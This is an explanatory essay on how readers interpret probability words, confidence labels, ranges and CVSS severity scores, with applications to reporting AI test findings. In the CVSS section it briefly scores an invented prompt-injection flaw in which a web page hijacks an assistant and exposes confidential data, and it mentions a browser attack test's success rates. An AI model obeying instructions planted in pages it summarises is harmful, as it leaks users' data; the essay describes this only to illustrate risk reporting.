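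If the number conveys most of the meaning, a writer might drop the word. A later experiment compared using a word, a numerical range, or both, based on NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60% to 90% and "unlikely" means 10% to 40%. About 1,200 Canadian and American adults from an online panel read an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Participants who saw only a word hardly distinguished "likely" from "unlikely", and the median estimate was close to 50% for each. Those who saw a range gave much better answers, and adding the word to the range made almost no difference.

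About 11% of the participants who saw only a probability word put the probability at 50% and gave no range around it, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. They may not have known how to turn the word into a number. The forecast may also have suggested 50% to them, because it gave the chance that half of the civilians would survive, or that half would die, and "half" was the only quantity in the sentence they saw.

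Between 2004 and 2011, one Canadian intelligence unit's reports gave odds out of ten beside probability words, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". According to the unit's manager, whose account Wintle and colleagues summarise, analysts resisted at first because the figures looked like scientific measurements, but later got used to them and paid more attention to their judgements.

### What else a probability word conveys

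Two phrases can convey the same probability but lead readers to different decisions. In an older experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would help as when its benefit was "quite uncertain". A separate group had assigned the two phrases the same numerical probability. "Some possibility" draws attention to reasons the treatment might work, and "quite uncertain" to reasons it might not.

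*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that probability words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the opposite. This should worry analysts who are supposed to stay neutral about policy. For example, a tester who calls an attack "unlikely" may seem to be advising a customer not to fix the flaw, even if the tester only meant that the attack had a 30% chance of happening.

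Readers may also take a probability word as a sign of how much experts agree. A news story, *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025), reports that in a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 UK residents, some of the IPCC's wording made people think that scientists were "divided" and that the predictions were implausible. These readers were confusing likelihood with expert agreement, since every scientist in a field can agree that an event has a 10% chance of happening.

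Some writers exploit the vagueness of words. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) ran experiments in which people could report an estimate to a receiver in numbers or words. They used words strategically when they wanted to persuade the receiver. In one experiment, academic researchers described the results of economics papers to government policymakers.

### Scales built from ordinary usage

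Organisations could also change their scales to match what readers already think the words mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues tried this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015). About 340 Americans gave a lowest, best and highest value for each of four IPCC terms. The researchers used these values to draw a curve for each person's reading of each term, showing how well every probability fitted it, and then averaged each term's curves. They assigned each term the range in which its average curve was higher than any other term's.

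On the resulting scale, "very likely" runs from 75% to 100%, "likely" from 40% to 75%, "unlikely" from 15% to 40% and "very unlikely" from 0% to 15%. The researchers checked it against British and Australian readers' interpretations of IPCC sentences. Among British readers, 50% of best estimates fell inside the new ranges, compared with 27% for the IPCC's official ranges. Among Australian readers, the figures were 45% and 25%. Both groups could consult the IPCC's table, which, if anything, favoured the official scale.

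Some of the improvement comes from widening the ranges. The new range for "very likely" spans 25 percentage points, while the IPCC's spans 10. But the new range for "likely" is about as wide as the old one and much lower, so an event with a 40% chance counts as "likely" even though it will probably not happen. The new scale also has no separate word for a 1% risk, which matters in safety work.

The same researchers then asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, fitted eight phrases. They used the ratings to give each phrase a range of probabilities, then tested the ranges on 27 British analysts. On average, 79% of the British analysts' interpretations fell inside the new ranges, compared with 56% for the ranges that British Defence Intelligence used at the time and 53% for the American ones.

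The Canadian analysts hardly distinguished between the phrases at each end of the scale. On average they put "very likely" at 83% and "almost certainly" at 84%. They put "remote chance" at 23%, slightly above "very unlikely" at 19%, although on the American scale "remote" means at most 5%. The answers for "remote chance" varied so widely that a few very high ones may have pulled up the average. Even so, an organisation can't safely assume that its own analysts will take "remote" to mean a risk below 5%.

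### Words, shades and line widths

In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (2025), Dhami, Witt and De Werd tested whether pictures could convey uncertainty better than words. The 62 participants, who were Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets, saw charts in which lines connected 12 people to an insurgent group, and estimated each person's chance of being a member. In one chart, the lines were labelled with English probability words, mostly from the current British scale. In the others, the lines varied in darkness or thickness.

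The researchers did not explain what a dark or thick line meant, because they wanted to see what people assumed. Of the participants, 93% took a thicker line to mean more probable and 81% took a darker line to mean more probable, so nearly one in five read the shading backwards. A key would presumably fix that for readers who consulted it, but the experiments with probability tables suggest that many would not.

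The researchers fitted a line for each participant to measure how well estimates followed the intended probabilities. A slope of 1 would mean that estimates rose by the same amount as the intended probabilities, and a slope of 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The average slope was 0.80 for words, 0.77 for darkness and 0.72 for thickness. The researchers ignored the direction of the slope for darkness and thickness, so a participant who read the shading backwards could still score 1.

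Words were significantly better than thickness, but not significantly better than darkness. Words also produced more consistent estimates. Four lines in each chart appeared twice under different letters, and participants gave the same estimate both times in 84% of cases for words, 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness. These results give little reason to replace words with shading. The experiment had no chart with numbers on the lines, so it doesn't show how words or shading compare with percentages.

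Participants also interpreted individual terms poorly. The median participant put "remote chance" at 30%, although on the British scale it means about 5% or less, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 65%. The median for "highly unlikely" was only 10%, which reverses the official order of the two terms. "Realistic possibility", which officially means just under 50%, came out at 60%. None of the participants was a native English speaker, which probably explains part of this, but the Canadian analysts also had trouble with "remote chance". Many readers of an AI company's system card will also be reading in a second language.

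### A percentage of what?

Readers can misread even a percentage if they don't know what it is a percentage of. The best-known example is a "30% chance of rain tomorrow", which meteorologists use to mean that it will rain on about three out of ten days with conditions like these. When psychologists asked pedestrians in five cities what the forecast meant, a majority gave this interpretation only in New York. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain 30% of the time, and the second most common was that it would rain over 30% of the area.

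Fischhoff noted in Issues in Science and Technology that a few forecasters would still rather say less about how much they know. That is the wrong response to such confusion, because saying less would not help someone who is unsure what the 30% in a forecast refers to.

A similar problem turned up in the Illinois experiment, where volunteers interpreted "likely" as a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suspected that the vagueness of "most extreme" caused the difference, but the events also differ in other ways, including how serious they sound. The researchers advised writers to define an event as precisely as possible before attaching a probability to it.

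Even experts may have trouble saying what an official probability measures. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) points out that the IPCC calculates some likelihoods with Bayesian methods and others with frequentist ones, which define probability differently. He argues that the likelihood terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis according to some method. If he is right, a reader who knows the probability range for every IPCC likelihood term still doesn't know exactly what "90%" means.

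### How readers misread "low confidence"

Suppose analysts report that an attack is likely, and a reader takes this to mean about 70%, give or take five points. The analysts then add that they have low confidence in the judgement. A reader who wants to know what the analysts think should widen the range, perhaps to between 50% and 90%, but keep the centre near 70%.

In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2022) found that experts and non-experts alike confused confidence with probability. They ran two experiments, one with 481 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts, and one with 624. When a confidence label changed, the probability ranges participants gave moved up or down the scale more than they widened or narrowed. A reader who makes this mistake takes "likely, with low confidence" to mean "somewhat less likely".

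Everyday speech encourages readers to mistake statements of confidence for statements of likelihood. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, a psychology paper about how people talk about uncertainty, classes both "I am fairly confident" and "I am 90% sure" as statements of confidence, even though the second includes a probability. Someone who says "I'm not very confident that the shop is open" usually means it may well be closed, and listeners don't expect a separate sentence giving the likelihood.

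Part of the shift could be reasonable if readers were giving their own opinion. A thinly sourced report should change a reader's mind less than a solid one. Someone who already thought an attack improbable should therefore give a lower estimate after the thinly sourced report than after the solid one, but someone who expected an attack should give a higher estimate. The label itself doesn't mean that an attack is less likely.

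A more serious error is to read "low confidence" as "probably false", which reverses the judgement instead of weakening it. Friedman and Zeckhauser quote an example from Michael Hayden, who was head of the CIA in 2007, when George W. Bush decided not to bomb a Syrian reactor. Hayden told Bush that the reactor was part of a weapons programme: "Of course it is." But he could offer that judgement only with low confidence, because his analysts could not find the programme's other parts, such as a plant for extracting weapons material. A listener who took this to mean "probably not" would have misunderstood him.

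Bush seems to have understood him correctly. He replied that his policy of pre-emptive attack required an imminent threat, and that a low-confidence estimate made a strike very hard to justify. He used the label to decide whether the evidence was good enough to act on, which is a separate question from whether the judgement was true.

The label "high confidence" can also confuse readers when it is left unexplained. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that in the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, it could have meant a 90% probability, or a probability of about 60% with most analysts agreeing that the judgement was probably correct.

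Readers can also forget the label altogether. There is less direct evidence for this, because Irwin and Mandel asked people to interpret labels in front of them, not to remember them later. But *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* draws on fuzzy-trace theory, which suggests a reason to expect it. According to the theory, people take both precise details and a simple overall meaning, or gist, from what they read. A policymaker might remember the gist that "an attack is coming" but forget both the likelihood and the confidence. The paper stresses the importance of communicating the gist alongside the details.

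A CIA statement in January 2025 could be misread in all three ways. The agency said with low confidence that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one, and added that both remained plausible. Some headlines dropped the confidence label and reported only that the CIA now favoured a laboratory leak. Others accurately added that the agency had low confidence in its finding, but this could lead readers to conclude that the CIA doubted the finding or even thought it was probably wrong. Readers who treated confidence as likelihood would have had to reconcile "more likely" with an apparently low probability.

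The statement meant that the CIA leaned towards a research-related origin on weak evidence. The agency didn't say how far it leaned. "More likely than" fits a probability of either 51% or 90%, so readers who wanted a number could only guess one from the confidence label.

### Whether confidence changes decisions

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested what happens when a writer replaces a confidence label with ordinary sentences. In August 2016 they surveyed 223 students at the National War College in Washington, with a response rate of 88%. Most of the students were mid-career American military officers, 32% came from civilian security agencies, and 12% were officers from other countries.

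Each participant read about three decisions: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and a restriction on air travel after reports of a terrorist plot. In the rescue scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a compound at either 60% or 75%. They also said whether they had little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether they disagreed significantly or minimally, and whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment. The researchers varied these details at random. Participants then rated statements such as "Decision makers should approve this proposal" on a seven-point scale.

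All three kinds of confidence affected the answers independently of the probability. Disagreement among the analysts and the prospect of new information had statistically significant effects on support for taking action, while the effect of the evidence's reliability fell just short of significance. Reliability mattered most when participants judged how hard it would be to defend the decision to the public. The prospect of new information appropriately had its largest effect on whether participants wanted to gather more information.

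Disagreement among analysts affected participants' support for delay mainly when the analysts did not expect their estimate to change. In that case, average agreement with gathering more information was 5.0 if the analysts disagreed and 4.3 if they didn't. When the analysts said their estimate could change, the figures were 5.3 and 5.2. Friedman and Zeckhauser interpret this as a sensible two-step rule in which participants first asked whether they would learn anything by waiting, and considered the disagreement only if they would not.

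A less flattering interpretation is that disagreement may have made these officials uneasy about acting at all. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so they leaned towards delay even when the analysts agreed with one another and expected little from further work. When the analysts disagreed, the officials wanted to wait longer for information that probably wouldn't come. In the rescue scenario, the rebels could have moved the hostages in the meantime.

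In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts, such as the chance that Britain would leave the European Union by the end of 2016. For each forecast, they rated how much reliable information they had, how far reasonable people might disagree, and how much their answer might change with further study. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. In a quarter of cases, two of the ratings were at least three points apart on a five-point scale. How the ratings differed also depended on the question. On Hillary Clinton's chances of becoming president, for example, participants thought they had plenty of reliable evidence and were unlikely to change their minds, but expected other reasonable people to disagree.

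Ordinary readers can evidently distinguish the parts of confidence when someone spells them out. Irwin and Mandel's participants, who had only the words "low", "moderate" and "high", confused confidence with probability. This suggests that the labels cause much of the confusion. But the two teams used different people and different tasks, and neither compared a label directly with a sentence that explained it.

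### From volunteers to officials

Most of these results come from students, online panels or people who had signed up to hear about research, so they may understate how well officials would do. On probability words, trained analysts don't seem to have much of an advantage. The British analysts' interpretations matched their own service's scale 56% of the time, while Wintle's volunteers matched the American scale 59% of the time without any guidance. The comparison is rough because the analysts also had to interpret the extreme phrases, which are the hardest.

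Analysts' answers were more internally consistent than the public's. Irwin and Mandel asked participants for a best estimate and for lower and upper limits, with other tasks in between. More than half of the non-experts gave contradictory answers for "likely" and "unlikely", such as a best estimate outside their own limits. About a quarter of the analysts did too, although writing such judgements is their job. Most people in both groups found numbers more informative than words. Most non-experts also preferred numbers, while the analysts were about evenly split between the two formats.

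None of these experiments tested ministers or their senior advisers on what "very likely" means. Dhami and colleagues say they used analysts because they had no access to policymakers. The main experiments on putting a range beside the word used volunteers rather than officials. The range should help officials too, because it works mostly by saving readers from having to look up the word's meaning, and busy officials are also unlikely to look it up. How much it would help them is unknown.

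Unlike most of these volunteers, officials can ask the author what a phrase meant, as the State Department chairman asked Sherman Kent in 1951. A customer or journalist who reads "very unlikely" in an AI company's system card usually has nobody to ask.

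## Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Readers who cannot question an author depend on the author to write down any doubts, but many experts are reluctant to do so. Fischhoff lists some of their reasons in Issues in Science and Technology. Some experts think the uncertainty is obvious, some think the audience won't understand it, and some expect criticism for admitting it. Those who expect criticism fear that readers will discount the finding and think less of whoever reported it.

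Admitting doubt can lower readers' trust in a figure or in its source. If the figure is shaky, readers should rely on it less, so lower trust in it may only mean that they understood the message. Lower trust in the source is harmful because it penalizes honesty and could lead readers to doubt the source's next finding.

Early studies gave some support to the fear that admitting doubt costs trust. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of participants, depending on the study, took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

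### Ranges and vague sentences

Larger experiments followed, beginning with those in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Another added a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third said that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

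Across the three topics, average trust in the number was 4.52 out of 7 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Trust in the report's writers was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, respectively.

The researchers ran three more online experiments and pooled the results. The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

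| Compared with no mention of uncertainty | Range added | Vague sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Part of the gap between the columns may arise because the range put the error at about 5% either way, while the vague sentence did not give its size. But readers paid little attention to a range's width, and doubling it did not make the number seem significantly more uncertain. In another experiment, an article reported that unemployment fell by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, and readers trusted the figure about as much as those who saw no range. They probably should have trusted it less, since the true fall could have been close to nothing. Trust did drop when the article wrote the same range as "±99,000".

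The words "estimated" and "around" had no detectable effect on how uncertain a number seemed. To most readers, a tester who writes "around 30%" has therefore admitted very little doubt.

The team also ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment answered a short survey. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure slightly less certain than readers who saw only 3.9%, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much.

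All of these numbers were official or scientific measurements. *Paper Summary*, from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, notes that the study did not test probabilities attached to beliefs. Many AI findings are probabilities of this kind, such as a 20% chance that a model has a misaligned tendency.

Forecasts are closer to such findings, and Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) included some in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In their first study, which used a present-day figure, 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care for COVID-19. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and did not significantly affect trust in the source. Describing the uncertainty in a vague sentence instead lowered trust in the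 number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. In a second study, 2,309 British adults read either the past week's daily deaths or a forecast for the next week. The range did not significantly lower trust in either case, while the vague sentence lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the studies had null results individually. The evidence has weaknesses, though. According to *How to reliably report uncertain data* (KFi, 2026), a trade-press summary, 27 of the 28 experiments used fictitious texts, and nearly all measured trust immediately after reading. In 18 of them, even the text meant to sound certain contained words such as "about" or "maybe". That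 last flaw may matter less than it seems, because readers take little notice of such words.

### Disagreement and prior beliefs

An average near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) asked about 600 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Participants then read, with or without a statement of uncertainty, that the vaccines were or were not linked to a facial paralysis called Bell's palsy. The statement lowered trust in the information and its source when the evidence fitted what participants already believed, and raised it when the evidence went against their beliefs. A second study, with 1,001 people and evidence about extreme weather, found the same pattern.

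Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such pattern when they divided readers by their attitudes to immigration. Dries and colleagues suggest that the messages in that earlier study may not have been controversial enough to produce it. If the result from Dries and colleagues holds for AI, a hedged warning would lose some trust among people already alarmed and gain some among sceptics.

The effect on trust also depends on the kind of doubt. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), which covered 43 articles, found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (*d* = 0.09), while reporting disagreement among experts slightly lowered it (*d* = −0.12). *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* found no study in which reporting disagreement helped. This complicates reporting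 on AI risks, because experts publicly disagree about many of them.

### Labels for the quality of evidence

A range covers only the doubt that someone can calculate. Doubt about the evidence itself usually appears as a label. In medicine, these labels come from the GRADE rating system, which runs from "very low" to "high". Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, tested such labels in two randomised trials with 2,140 Americans. Participants saw a graphic in which eye protection cut the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19 from 16% to 5.5%. In the second trial, some versions of the graphic labelled the quality of the evidence "high", some labelled it "low", and some left this information out.

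| Average rating out of 7 | "Low" quality | No label | "High" quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Effectiveness of eye protection | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |

Compared with no label, the "low" label significantly lowered ratings, but the "high" label did not significantly change them. The researchers concluded that people treat unlabelled evidence as if it were high quality. This slightly overstates the result, because the unlabelled ratings lie about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high". Still, readers clearly gave the unlabelled graphic more credit than it deserved, since the original, from the medical journal The Lancet, rated the evidence for eye protection as low.

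Participants who saw "low" also thought eye protection worked less well, although the percentages were the same. This resembles the way readers of intelligence reports mistake low confidence for low likelihood. It could also be reasonable, if people who doubted the evidence fell back on their own more modest expectations.

In *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) tested whether writers can reduce the effect of admitting that the quality of evidence is low by saying instead that it is unknown, or by explaining why it is low. They ran three experiments with 6,489 British participants, using the death rate among people who tested positive for COVID-19. Telling people that the quality "could be high or could be low" had much the same effect as telling them it was low. Adding a reason, such as a lack of data,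 made no significant difference.

Admitting that evidence is weak reduces trust, while admitting sampling error mostly does not. Readers give the benefit of the doubt to a developer who publishes a test result without commenting on the quality of the test. A more careful competitor who calls similar evidence "low quality" will probably look worse.

### When the evidence changes

Most of these experiments end before participants learn whether the message was right. An exception is *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022), in which 328 British adults imagined a government representative announcing a new vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective, and half that it was between 50% and 70% effective because the data did not allow a more precise estimate. Everyone then read that, a week later, the most reliable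 research put the figure nearer 40%.

At first, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups but fell further among those who had heard the confident announcement, leaving a gap of *d* = 0.34. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further. The range may not explain the whole difference, since the confident announcement also promised an end to restrictions, while the other said only that they might end.

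Dries, McDowell and colleagues found a similar protective effect in *When evidence changes*, a study of 800 participants in which a fictitious health authority announced that there was no link between a vaccine and heart inflammation.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, an experiment from November 2026, compares a generic disclaimer on a health chatbot with messages that describe specific risks. Some of these messages also explain how the risks arise. The researchers predicted that the fuller messages would lower people's trust in the chatbot and make them more confident in deciding when to rely on it. They were studying trust in the chatbot, not in whoever issues the warning.

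### Whether to hedge a warning about AI

People who warn about catastrophic risks from AI disagree about how much doubt to show in public. Some want confident warnings because, they argue, governments do not act urgently on the hedged language researchers use with one another. They also think overconfidence damages credibility mainly with technical experts, while the people who matter now are the public and policymakers. Because they believe catastrophe is likely and time is short, they want brief public messages to sound sure, with the caveats in longer documents.

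Others expect that some warnings will inevitably look like false alarms. They fear that opponents will use those warnings against everyone who raises the alarm later, and they think stating the uncertainty from the start makes this harder.

The ordinary adults in Batteux's study punished overconfidence, which is evidence that technical experts aren't the only people who do. In real life, though, many people would never hear that an earlier warning had been wrong.

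Evidence on whether hedging prevents action is mixed, and none of it measures political action. The range in the vaccine announcement did not make people less willing to be vaccinated. Labeling evidence "low quality" rather than "high quality" reduced people's intention to wear eye protection in only one of two trials. The military officers in Friedman and Zeckhauser's study were less willing to support an operation when analysts disagreed or expected to learn more. So doubts about the evidence can weaken support for acting, but a range around a number seems to do little harm.

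Hedged messages may also do better with the people who most need persuading. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that set out risks, benefits and uncertainties. Sceptical and neutral readers trusted the balanced messages more, and supporters trusted both kinds equally. A message can also admit doubt and still call for action. In a Canadian study described in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, people read that experts disagreed about a fictitious microbe in tap water. They trusted the government marginally more when it called the microbe a potential risk and recommended precautions.

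The case for caution has not been fully tested either. Batteux and colleagues measured trust in one speaker after one claim went wrong, but the fear is that a failed warning will discredit a different one years later. Fischhoff gives a plausible example of this, though it rests on his judgement rather than an experiment. Health officials who seemed to imply a 70% chance of a bird flu pandemic would have looked alarmist when none came, and more so if they had then sounded just as worried about swine flu.

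Much of the dispute over admitting doubt depends on how much time people believe is left. Someone who believes there will be no second chance to warn has little reason to save credibility for later, and experiments on trust cannot settle whether that belief is correct.

### What the sender stands to gain

The sources in these experiments were mostly officials and statisticians with nothing obvious to gain. People who report AI findings often do have something to gain, and different people benefit from different mistakes by their audience. A security software vendor profits if customers overestimate how likely an attack is. A researcher who wants attention benefits if readers mistake one striking failure in a contrived test for a general tendency. A company grading its own model benefits if readers overestimate how reliably its tests would have caught a problem, which is one reason for outside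 review.

Anthropic's browser test produced one success rate per attempt and another, twice as high, per environment. A security vendor and a developer would probably quote different rates, and neither would have to lie. Fischhoff adds that experts may fear their superiors will reward "bravado or waffling" over candour. Waffling is safe for experts because nobody can show that a vague statement was wrong.

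Readers who suspect a motive can discount a claim, but they have to guess by how much. A record of the source's past calibration would let them measure the discount. Suppose a testing team has published 100 findings, each with a probability that another team will reproduce it. It gave 50 of them a 90% chance, and 35 were reproduced. It gave the other 50 a 50% chance, and 15 were reproduced. A reader can now treat this team's "90%" as about 70% and its "50%" as about 30%. Fifty cases are enough to show that the 90% figure is inflated, since the 95% Wilson interval for 35 out of 50 runs from 56% to 81%.

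The Brier score measures the benefit. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the finding held up and 0 if it did not:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. This team scores 0.25, the same as someone who gives every finding a 50% chance. With the corrected probabilities, the score falls to 0.21. The team could already tell strong findings from weak ones, but its overconfidence had hidden this.

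Hardly any records exist of how accurate past AI findings proved to be. Most findings come without a numerical probability, and many are worded too vaguely to check, such as a claim that a model "could assist" an attacker. Developers replace models within months, often before outsiders have tried to reproduce the results. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but an estimate that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year may go untested for decades. Warnings can also change the outcome. If a developer fixes a flaw after a warning and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the warning was accurate or exaggerated.

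## Severity scores for security vulnerabilities

Few AI findings come with a number that readers can compare across findings, but most known flaws in ordinary software do, usually a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). By early November 2026, 93,450 flaws had been added that year to the public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells vulnerability data. The designers of CVSS meant the score to express severity alone, but customers often read it as risk. Until 2023, one optional version of the score was also lowered slightly to reflect doubt.

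### How a score is calculated

FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, a rater answers eight questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a *base score*.

| Metric | What the rater decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to be | network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
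| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | none 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether anyone besides the attacker has to take part | none 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component's own security boundary | unchanged or changed |
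| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), rated separately | How badly the attack exposes data, alters data or interrupts the service | high 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

If the scope is unchanged, the formula adds one part for how easy the attack is and another for how much damage it does:

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \left[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\right]$$

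The base score is the sum, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. It is zero if there is no impact. If the scope changes, slightly different weights and formulas usually give a higher score.

In the invented finding about the hijacked assistant, the attack comes over the network and needs no privileges. A rater might call its complexity low, say that it requires user interaction because an employee has to ask for a summary of the page, and rate the loss of confidentiality as high. Exploitability is then 2.84 and impact is 3.60, so the base score is 6.5.

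Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are "low", 4.0 to 6.9 "medium", 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and 9.0 to 10.0 "critical". The flaw in the hijacked assistant is therefore medium severity, although the testers called it critical.

The base score deliberately excludes circumstances that change over time or differ between users. Two optional groups of metrics adjust the score for these. In version 3.1, the *temporal* metrics covered whether attack code existed, whether a fix was available and how credible the report was. The *environmental* metrics let an organisation answer the base questions again for its own set-up, where the assistant might, for example, have no access to customer records. Version 4.0, which FIRST published in 2023, renames the temporal metrics "threat" metrics and adds letters to show which groups a score includes. "CVSS-B" is a base score alone, and "CVSS-BTE" also includes the threat and environmental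 metrics.

### Where version 3.1 put confidence

Report Confidence, the temporal metric for credibility, was the closest CVSS came to a measure of analytic confidence. A rater could mark a report as "confirmed" if, for instance, the vendor had acknowledged the flaw or other people could reproduce it. "Reasonable" meant researchers had published significant details but were not fully sure of the cause. "Unknown" was for reports of harm whose cause was uncertain or disputed. The formula multiplied the base score by 1.00, 0.96 or 0.92 respectively.

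An unconfirmed vulnerability with a score of 9.8 therefore dropped to 9.016, which rounds up to 9.1 and is still critical. One with a score of 7.5 dropped to 6.9 and went from high to medium. Whether the label changed depended on where the original score fell within its severity band, not on how serious the doubt was.

The size of the discount is also hard to justify. If a report has an even chance of being false, the expected harm is half that of a confirmed flaw, but the metric lowered the score by at most 8%. A reader who saw only "9.1" could not tell whether it was a well-established 9.1 or a doubtful 9.8 that had been lowered. American intelligence agencies state likelihood and confidence separately to avoid this confusion.

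Leaving the metric blank had the same effect as choosing "confirmed". Unassessed reports therefore received too much credit, as unlabelled medical evidence did from readers.

FIRST dropped Report Confidence in version 4.0, along with the metric for available fixes, and presented the change as a simplification. Boechat, Ribas and colleagues (2021), in *Is Vulnerability Report Confidence Redundant?*, had already argued that raters could infer a report's credibility from the other two temporal metrics. This is plausible once working attack code is circulating or the vendor has released a fix, because few people will then doubt that the flaw exists. Before that, a missing fix could mean that the vendor is slow or that there is nothing to fix. Most flaws reported by AI models are still at this earlier stage, when customers most need a statement of confidence.

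Version 4.0 therefore has no metric for doubt about whether a flaw is real. Its remaining threat metric has the value "unreported" for flaws with no known attacks or public attack code, but this value describes what attackers have done, not how good the evidence for the flaw is. Removing the discount for doubt made the score a cleaner measure of severity, but FIRST did not add a separate confidence label, so anyone who publishes a score has to state their confidence in words.

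### How far raters agree

Two people who rate the same flaw often give different answers. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work. Each rated four of eight flaws using version 3.1. For a Google Chrome flaw that attackers could exploit through a malicious web page, about 70% chose "network" as the attack vector and 30% chose "local". Another flaw let an attacker plant code on a web page, and the code ran whenever someone visited. Only 58% said this attack required user interaction, which is the official answer because the victim has to open the page.

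Participants had the most trouble with scope, splitting roughly 60 to 40 on it for each of the five flaws where the researchers compared answers. One participant compared asking ten people about scope to tossing ten coins.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate, but about 30% of participants had never read them. The median assessment took five minutes. One participant admitted choosing "physical" as the attack vector for a minor web server weakness to force a low score.

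Nine months later, 59 of the participants each rated two of the same weaknesses again, with no new information. Of these participants, 68% put at least one of the two in a different severity band. For individual weaknesses, the share was between 34% and 56%, and 43% of all repeated ratings changed band. The 43% figure is probably higher than it would be for typical flaws, because the researchers picked two of the four weaknesses in this round for the disagreement about them in the first, and the other two were cases of missing precautions, which some participants did not consider vulnerabilities at all.

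The formula itself causes much less of the disagreement. Its maintainers sorted a set of real flaws into severity levels and fitted an equation to those judgements. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) tested the equation in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Twelve of the maintainers judged the relative severity of 66 combinations of answers, which together covered 90% of the flaws in the government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The researchers merged these judgements by a voting method and looked for the scores closest to the official ones that were fully consistent with the merged judgements. The official scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 points at most.

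Once the answers are settled, the formula closely matches its designers' opinions. Changing one disputed answer shifts the score far more than the remaining mismatch does. If the rater of the hijacked assistant decides that the scope changed, the score rises from 6.5 to 7.4 and the flaw becomes high-severity. The test compared the formula only with expert opinion, so it does not show that flaws with higher scores do more damage in practice.

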